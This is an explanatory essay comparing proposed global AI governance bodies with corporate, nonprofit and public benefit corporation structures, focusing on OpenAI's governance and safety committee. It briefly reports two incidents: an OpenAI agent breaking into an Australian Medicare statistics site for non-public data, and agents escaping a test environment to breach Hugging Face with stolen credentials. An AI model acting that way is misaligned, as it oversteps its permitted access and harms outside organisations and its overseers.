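# Designs for a global body to coordinate advanced AI, compared with corporate, nonprofit and public-benefit models

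## What would a global body for advanced AI have to do?

A global body for advanced AI would be an organisation, public or private, that makes or applies rules across countries for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers, politicians and AI companies have put forward dozens of proposals for one. Many copy an older institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Others would leave the work to AI companies, through agreements among them or through their own legal form. The question arises because a few firms build frontier AI under the laws of a few countries, but it affects people in every country.

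### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by operating software itself. This one was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public ones, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of these events, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

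OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. They told Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the email for nearly 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or login credentials. Later that month, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described the breach as part of "an emerging global challenge". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had by then named four Australian agencies whose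 systems its models had accessed.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The case shows how little Australia could do. In September, OpenAI had in effect decided for itself when and how to disclose the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of that disclosure inadequate, but recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Services Australia could examine its own servers, but the model and the records of its runs stayed with OpenAI. It was also unclear whether anyone could punish the company. Albanese gave no direct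 answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Australia has since chosen a national remedy, announcing in November an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, lists regulating at home and relying on the rules' effects abroad as one of several alternatives to a new global body. This approach suits a market as large as the European Union's, which few companies can afford to leave. Australian officials seem less sure of their influence over developers. One of their recommendations is to encourage frontier AI firms to set up research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage" with them, though a poorer country would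 have less to offer these firms.

None of this proves that the world needs a new organisation. Part of the delay happened inside the Australian government, and a reporting law could deal with much of the rest. But PM&C noted comparable incidents outside Australia and asked for international cooperation on standards and oversight as well as national rules. Albanese also said the breaches had reinforced the need for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

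### Why states and firms might coordinate

The plainest reason for a global body is that harm from AI crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that people can use an AI product far from where a company built it, and that misuse and accidents spread just as easily. They were thinking mainly of cyberweapons and dangerous chemicals. A country with excellent rules therefore remains exposed to models that other countries permit. Economists call this an externality: harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides, as when a factory dirties the water of a town downstream. Ho and colleagues also cited estimates that the cost of computation to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more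 people could cause such harm.

Rivalry makes the problem harder to solve country by country. Suppose two governments would each like developers to test every new model for six months before release. If only one requires it, its companies lose half a year to their competitors abroad. Both governments may then drop the requirement, even though both would prefer that everyone test. Companies face the same pressure from one another, and PM&C wanted regulation to create incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. A shared rule could remove the disadvantage if each side can verify that the other is following it. Ho and colleagues expected such verification to be difficult, at least for agreements that bind states' own AI development. Governments may fear that others will cheat undetected and that inspectors will take confidential information home.

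A global body might also have to address unequal access. Most societies cannot afford to build frontier AI, and the companies that can may not price it for poor countries or make it work well in their languages. Conflicting national rules can also keep useful products out. This is the weakest of the three arguments for a new global body, for reasons that Ho and colleagues gave themselves. Lack of education and infrastructure holds people back more than lack of access to a model does, so existing development programmes might do more good. Sharing also conflicts with safety, since a model powerful enough to be worth sharing may be dangerous if misused.

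### What the proposed bodies would do

The authors of *International AI Institutions* collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, according to what each institution would do:

1. Scientific consensus-building: experts assess what AI can do and what risks it carries, without prescribing policy, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
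2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting: governments meet to agree on acceptable conduct, often in non-binding form, as they do in the G7 and the G20.
3. Coordination of policy and regulation: a central body aligns national rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.
4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions: inspectors or licensing authorities stop anyone from making or spreading what the rules forbid, with the IAEA as the favourite precedent.
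5. Stabilisation and emergency response: a body gives early warning of incidents and coordinates the reaction, much as the World Health Organization does when it declares an international health emergency.
6. International joint research: states pool money and scientists in one project, as at CERN, and in some versions forbid everyone else to do the same work.
7. Distribution of benefits and access: a body brings the technology to people who would otherwise go without, as Gavi does with vaccines.

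Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the models and computing power to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

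Both lists are early proposals, far from a draft charter. Ho and colleagues did not argue that their grouping was the most promising one, and the Institute for Law and AI's review mostly catalogues other people's ideas without assessing whether they would work. The precedents borrowed from other fields also have limits. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, warned that AI technologies will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, though the comparisons are a useful starting point.

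The Medicare breach falls under emergency response, for which *International AI Institutions* records relatively few proposals and which is not a main task of any of the four bodies. The review identifies the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a promising model. A similar duty for AI could have brought the news to Australia in mid-August, about four weeks sooner. The news could hardly have come earlier than that, because OpenAI appears to have found the incident only when its staff went back through old runs. The other eight weeks of delay arose because OpenAI had not detected the breach, and somebody would have to set standards for how developers monitor their own agents to shorten that period.

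### Four kinds of organisation

A private or public organisation could in principle do any of these jobs. A corporate design uses an ordinary company, which shareholders own and which may pay them its profits. A nonprofit may also earn money, but it may not distribute profit to owners. A public-benefit design uses a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Directors' legal duties differ among the three forms, but all three exist under domestic law, which the legislature that wrote it can change.

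In an intergovernmental design, states agree to create an international organisation with its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and hold rights in its own name. *International AI Institutions* uses the term more broadly to include informal groups such as the G7. Some designs are mixed, such as the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would have both governments and companies as partners.

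### Seven tests

Knowing what a body should do doesn't tell us whether it could do it. The Institute for Law and AI's review leaves several questions for later research, including whether members should decide by consensus or by majority and how a body should update its mission as AI changes. Seven tests cover these questions and the other points on which a design can fail. Owners who run a block of flats through an association face a small-scale version of each test.

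1. Mandate. What may the body do, and where does its job stop? Owners who found an association to look after the roof, the lift and the stairs have given it no say over anybody's kitchen.
2. Members and votes. Who belongs, and how much does each vote count? One vote per flat suits the owners of small flats, votes by floor area suit the owners of large ones, and tenants may have no vote at all although they live with every decision.
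3. Money. Who pays, and can they stop? If the owner of the penthouse covers half the fees, the neighbours will think twice before they fine the penthouse, and a regulator that depends on a few payers runs the same risk of capture (control by those it regulates or those who fund it).
4. Access to information. Can the body find things out for itself? When water drips through a third-floor ceiling, somebody needs the right to enter the flat above, whatever its owner says about the pipes; in international agreements the word for checking of this sort is verification.
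5. Enforcement. What happens to a member that breaks the rules? An association that can only write letters will not silence the drummer on the second floor, while one that can impose fines or go to court might.
6. Change and dissolution. Who can rewrite the rules or close the body down? Where three-quarters of the votes are enough, a developer who buys three-quarters of the flats can turn the building into a hotel, even if the founding document promised homes.
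7. Accountability. To whom do the people in charge answer, and who can remove them? Owners who suspect that the treasurer gave the painting contract to a cousin need to see the accounts and to be able to elect someone else.

Doing well on one test can make a design do much worse on another. Ho and colleagues expected a broad membership to slow down standard-setting, so smaller groups of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first. The states left out at the start might then be harder to enlist. More intrusive monitoring would give the body more information, but it would be harder to get states to agree to it.

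## Whom must a corporation, a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation serve?

The three private forms differ most in whose interests their directors must serve. Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for someone else's interest, or for a purpose, and not for their own interest. Each US state writes its own company law. This comparison uses Delaware's because many large American companies incorporate there, wherever their offices are. Every publicly traded PBC was a Delaware company when Dammann (2024) studied them in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*.

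| | Ordinary corporation | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Shareholders | Nobody | Shareholders |
| Whom do directors serve? | Shareholders | The purpose in its founding document | Shareholders, the people it affects and a stated public benefit, in balance |
| Who can sue over that duty? | Any shareholder | Mainly the state's attorney general | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
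| Who can replace the board? | Shareholders | The board itself, or members if it has them | Shareholders |
| What happens to surplus money? | The company reinvests it or pays it to shareholders | It stays with the purpose | The company reinvests it or pays it to shareholders |

A company can change some of these defaults in its charter, as Anthropic has done by letting a trust elect most of its directors.

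Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or neighbours only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use everything it earns for its purpose. Since no owner has a financial reason to watch them, the attorney general can take them to court if they misuse the assets.

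Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the directors' duty to balance interests. Among outsiders, the duty covers only those whom the company's conduct "materially" affects. At least every two years, the company must also send shareholders a statement with the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring them, and facts about the company's progress and an assessment of it. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it. In most other respects, a PBC is an ordinary corporation.

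### A safety test and a $2 billion delay

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model when a safety test suggests that it could help criminals to shut down hospital networks. A repair would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. The directors estimate that an immediate release carries a 10% chance of a serious attack, and that the repair would remove the danger. (The example assumes that the decision reaches the board at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule to that effect in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.)

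In an ordinary corporation, the answer depends on who would pay for the attack. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $30 billion, the expected loss is a tenth of that, or $3 billion, and shareholders do better by waiting. If instead the hospitals would suffer $30 billion of damage and recover only $5 billion from the company, its expected loss is $500 million, and the delay leaves shareholders $1.5 billion worse off. The board may not accept that loss just to spare the hospitals.

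In practice the board has wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, on good information and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays and records reputation as its reason is probably safe. A shareholder with a single share may still sue on the company's behalf, because Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits in an ordinary corporation, according to a corporate law text on OpenCasebook. The board must obey any safety law and must not ignore the warning, but it owes the hospitals no duty to wait.

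If a nonprofit whose purpose is to develop AI safely for the public faced the same decision, the $2 billion would matter only for what it could do for that purpose, and nobody would own shares that could fall in value. The directors may wait, or they may release the model if they honestly believe that $2 billion of safety research would prevent more harm than the early release would cause. They must not release it to enrich themselves or a business partner. The attorney general could challenge them, though officials are probably more comfortable pursuing missing money than second-guessing a technical judgement about risk.

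A PBC's directors must inform themselves about the shareholders' $2 billion, the hospitals and their patients, and the company's stated public benefit. They may then choose to wait, even if that leaves shareholders $1.5 billion worse off, and say openly why, or they may choose to release immediately. Section 365 gives a safe harbour, or legal protection, to a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not normally count as a conflict of interest under this section, so a director with $100 million in shares could vote for immediate release and still be "disinterested".

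Suing over the balance is also harder than suing an ordinary board. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion before it went public. At that valuation, 2% was worth nearly $20 billion, a stake only a handful of investors could have held. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, $2 million worth has been enough.

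In a PBC, as in an ordinary corporation, shareholders who want the $2 billion can elect directors who will release the model, which is simpler than suing. Dammann warned that investor pressure could lead a PBC to abandon its social goals in practice without changing its charter.

### When someone offers to buy the company

The duty to shareholders is strictest when a board sells control of the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. He said Twitter's directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum, because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed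 the effect on public debate against the price.

Gadinis's example depends on the advisers' valuation. Delaware courts let an ordinary board reject a generous bid when it believes that shareholders will gain more by keeping the company. Twitter's directors could hardly have believed that if their own advisers had told them the opposite, and distrust of the buyer would not have been reason enough to refuse. A PBC board could have refused for that reason, but the law would also have let it accept.

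For 13 years after Delaware created the PBC, no court there ruled on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the first ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* of 29 July 2026, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. MPower, a PBC that finances student loans, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The lenders already owned about a quarter of its shares, and the deal allowed them to raise that to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. In an ordinary corporation, those directors would have had to seek the best price reasonably available, a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. The judge held that this rule cannot bind a PBC board, because a duty to maximise the price contradicts the board's duty to balance shareholders' interests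 with other interests.

The shareholders lost, for reasons that suggest such suits are hard to win. They had complained only that the directors did not search widely enough for a better deal. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the court wanted facts showing that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests. It also read the "sound judgment" clause as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower had received the loan it needed. On this reading the clause would not help the hospitals much either, since releasing even a dangerous model is not waste if it earns $2 billion.

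### People outside the company

None of this would have helped Australia after OpenAI's agent broke into the country's Medicare website. Section 365 requires PBC directors to consider the people the company affects, but this requirement creates no duty to those people. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. A person injured by a model may have a claim under ordinary injury law, and a government can prosecute crimes on its territory, but neither can ask a Delaware court to hold the company to its public purpose.

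A foreign government could gain the right to sue a publicly traded PBC by buying $2 million of its shares, enough to meet the minimum holding. But it would be suing as a shareholder, and in the usual kind of suit, brought on the company's behalf, it could challenge only decisions made after it bought the shares. It would also face the safe harbour that defeated MPower's investors. A poor country might reasonably find this an unsuitable way to seek protection from an AI company.

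A nonprofit does have a public enforcer, the state attorney general, but that official answers to a single US state. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 to block OpenAI's planned restructuring because they feared for its charitable purpose. The petitioners could not compel the attorneys general to act. A foreign ministry has no stronger right, and people in other countries cannot vote an attorney general out.

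Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether there are grounds for complaint. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of OpenAI that companies have to publish so little that outsiders cannot easily judge their governance. A PBC's statement to its shareholders does not solve this problem, because the board does not have to publish it and chooses the standards it reports against.

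### DeepMind's bid for independence and xAI's change of mind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's senior managers later spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, which they thought suited such sensitive research. They suggested a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, according to the same report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google instead left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

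DeepMind's managers could not insist on a new structure, because Google owned the laboratory and had to consent. Whatever independence DeepMind had depended on custom and on the people in charge. One of them, co-founder Demis Hassabis, moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared the separation between the laboratory and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

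Elon Musk's AI company xAI began with the kind of legal commitment that DeepMind's managers had wanted, and gave it up within about a year. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, to have a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report. CNBC found in Nevada's records that xAI dropped the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* points out that Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI. The change attracted so little notice that a year later Fortune still cited xAI as an example of an AI company that had chosen the form. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since absorbed xAI.

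Giving up PBC status is easy in Delaware too. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, which normally requires a board proposal and the votes of a majority of the shares. It can require a larger majority for this change, but Dammann found that only four of the 19 PBCs that had gone public by the end of 2023 did so (excluding shell companies that exist only to merge with another business). Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, but not to give up PBC status.

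### Does the duty to balance change anything?

Supporters of the public benefit corporation value the freedom it gives directors. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review article, argues that boards that take their duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. This freedom could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a board may need to stop a release within days, on evidence too uncertain to satisfy a court. If the duty were rigid, shareholders might sue over delays, or outsiders over releases.

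Critics reply that the same freedom protects a board that does nothing. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) summarised their charge as "greenwash", a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. After MPower, the critics have the stronger argument on enforcement. The supporters are right on the narrower point that a willing board may put safety first, and *Drakes Landing* strengthened their case.

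In Anthropic's prospectus, the founders describe a real delay of this sort, in which the company gave up substantial revenue by holding back its most capable model until the safeguards were good enough. This is some evidence that a PBC will accept a loss for safety, but weak evidence that its legal form was the reason. Gadinis (2026) observed that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks and drugmakers, which pay for trust and predictability. An ordinary corporation's board could have justified the same delay if it had those customers. Gadinis also thinks that unusual governance can protect a company's promise but cannot fulfil it alone, because companies tend to hide their failures. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did.

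There is little broader evidence on how PBCs behave. Dammann compared each of the 19 PBCs with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been on the market equally long. Rating agencies' scores for environmental and social conduct did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few PBCs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, and such scores are weak evidence of how a company would handle a dangerous product. The earlier listed PBCs are also a poor guide to AI companies. They include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, for which a delay would cost less than $2 billion, as well as the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva. All are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

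Outside checks seem to improve at least the reports that benefit corporations write. Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026), in *Mandatory ambiguity*, scored every report filed under Minnesota's benefit corporation law from 2016 to 2024. Companies certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses firms' social and environmental conduct, wrote longer and better reports, and the researchers concluded that certification was the cause. Sixteen of Dammann's 19 companies had obtained B Lab certification for themselves or a subsidiary, although Delaware does not require it.

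## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control in 2019, and turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025. No other frontier AI developer has been under nonprofit control for as long. The nonprofit's board held formal power throughout, but it depended on donors, and later on Microsoft and OpenAI's own staff, for what it needed to build AI.

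### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the other founders wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. No shareholder could outvote the nonprofit's board, but the organisation needed donors. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but only about $130 million arrived.

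In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The clause addresses the danger that laboratories in a close race will skimp on safety, since one can end the race by joining the other. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI, and no rival or government can invoke the clause.

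Donations could not pay for the computing power that larger models needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors' profits were capped, originally at 100 times the investment, and that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If someone invested $10 million and their share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

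The nonprofit's board ran the new company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. Microsoft still became hard to refuse, because it invested $1 billion in 2019, had committed about $13 billion by 2023, and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Employees also held stakes in the company's profits, which gave them a financial reason to want it to grow.

### Five days in November 2023

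On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. They had the legal right to do this without asking anyone, and Microsoft heard of it only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have kept legal control of the company, but it would have had hardly any staff. Late on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four soon left the board.

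The dismissal was a poor test of whether a nonprofit can stop a dangerous model. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety, according to OpenAI's summary. The board never told employees of any danger that might have changed their minds. Directors who halted a release and published their evidence might find more support, especially among staff who joined for the mission. But the same employees and funder could also withdraw their support over a safety decision that cost them money.

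### A plan to end nonprofit control

Journalists reported in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control. In December, OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded. Under its plan, a PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board was thus proposing to give up its own control. Most of its members had joined since Altman's dismissal. Investors influenced the timetable. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its 2025 funding conditional on the restructuring.

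The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could go to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Campaigners pressed both attorneys general to act. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this reversal partly to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta.

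Neither of the two state officials had to sue. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring while investors waited for it, and that possibility probably gave the officials more influence over OpenAI's structure than any donor or foreign government had.

### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, a rearrangement of who owns and controls the business, on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, compares the result with the old structure and the abandoned plan. The main differences are these:

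| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors of the business? | The nonprofit's own board runs it | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, by press reports, and all profit above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion, by press reports | 26% of the shares, and a right to more if their value rises tenfold |
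| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's control of the whole business | The charity, but not the business | The nonprofit's use of its remaining powers, and OpenAI's promises to them |

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation has a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, however much of the company it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI allows the Foundation's board to give up those shares.

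The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can shareholders with two-thirds of the votes, as Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's charter. Shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership, overruling the Foundation in October 2025 would have required about 90% of the other shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. New share sales would lower that threshold, to about 78% if the Foundation's stake fell to 15%. Shareholders could then remove a director they thought cared too much about safety, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

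On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance, which still applies to other decisions. In the earlier example of a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, OpenAI's board may not count the $2 billion cost of a delay as a loss to shareholders. It could still argue that $2 billion would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would release a similar model first, since both arguments appeal to the mission. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and mission may also conflict.

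### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's most direct power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can stop OpenAI from releasing systems it finds unsafe. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, The Decoder described it as sharing the power to delay a release with the full board. Under the firmer 2025 agreements, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives it an approval right over safety decisions.

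Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far this authority extends, because the September 2024 board resolution that sets it out is not public. The committee also depends on the company for information. Kolter may attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, but part-time directors cannot inspect thousands of employees' work themselves. Not For Private Gain therefore called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts.

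The two boards also consist almost entirely of the same people. In October 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and the agreements gave OpenAI one year to add a second such director. When the Foundation checks the PBC, most of its directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions. California's remedy is annual training on the directors' duties to each board, which the PBC's own compliance chief helps to provide. This may help directors who are confused about which role applies, but it does not make the Foundation's review more independent.

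The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the recapitalisation. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper, more than half of the $25 billion it has committed to health research and to technical work on AI's risks. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of these shares could bias the committee towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

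### What the attorneys general can still do

California's agreement still applies after the deal's closing. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of the Foundation's own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review any of these steps at the Foundation's expense. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. The PBC must also publish a progress report at least once a year, which Delaware's PBC law does not require.

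Notice gives the attorney general time to object to a change, but no power to veto it. The office would have to go to court to stop the change, and a court in San Francisco hears disputes under the agreement. The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. However, technical judgements about risk are hard to challenge in court.

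The 2018 Charter also survived, in a weaker form than its wording suggests. The PBC must publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, which Jennings's office regarded as a key concession. But the Charter's promise to stop competing is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise does not legally bind the company.

### The dispute over the settlement

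OpenAI argues that money and mission now support each other. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more its nonprofit can give away. He called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The claim about money is partly right. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have had little unless the company made enormous profits. It now owns a quarter of a very valuable company, whether or not AGI is ever built.

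The nonprofit gave up the most in the scenario where AGI makes OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars. The old caps would have sent most of the excess to the nonprofit, but shareholders will now keep their full portion. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares, Transformer reported. Outsiders can't determine whether the price was fair, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the last caps or the number of extra shares the Foundation could receive.

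Public Citizen, a US consumer group, rejected the restructuring outright as an "impermissible" subordination of the nonprofit to the for-profit company. Not For Private Gain also argues that it runs against the charitable mission, and objects to the loss of an earlier commitment that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. But it concedes that the outcome is a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, and that OpenAI has in most respects kept the ability to build AGI safely. It also acknowledges that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more in practice than before, since they now have scheduled meetings and specific promises to enforce.

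The critics are more persuasive about who sits on the Foundation's board than about the rules that govern it. The board has the legal means to put safety first, including the right to choose every director of the business. But nearly all its members also help to run that business, and the public has little way of knowing whether safety or the business comes first in their decisions.

### A slowdown in 2026

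A serious test came within nine months, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as a major setback for research. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

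OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it placed in its highest category of cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delays to the company's internal safety rules. Neither announcement of the slowdown mentions the committee, so there is no public evidence that it has ever used its halt power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had. Perhaps management acted early enough that the committee did not need to intervene, which would be a good sign. The committee may also have pressed for the delays in private, or it may only have watched.

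A power to halt releases would come too late to prevent some of the harm. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare website was an internal model, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. The committee oversees development as well as release and may require other safeguards, but it needs somebody to tell it what is happening inside the company. OpenAI has since reorganised that work, moving specialists in biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This puts them closer to the engineering, and other security organisations have made the same choice. It may also leave them reporting to people whose projects they could delay.

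### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market

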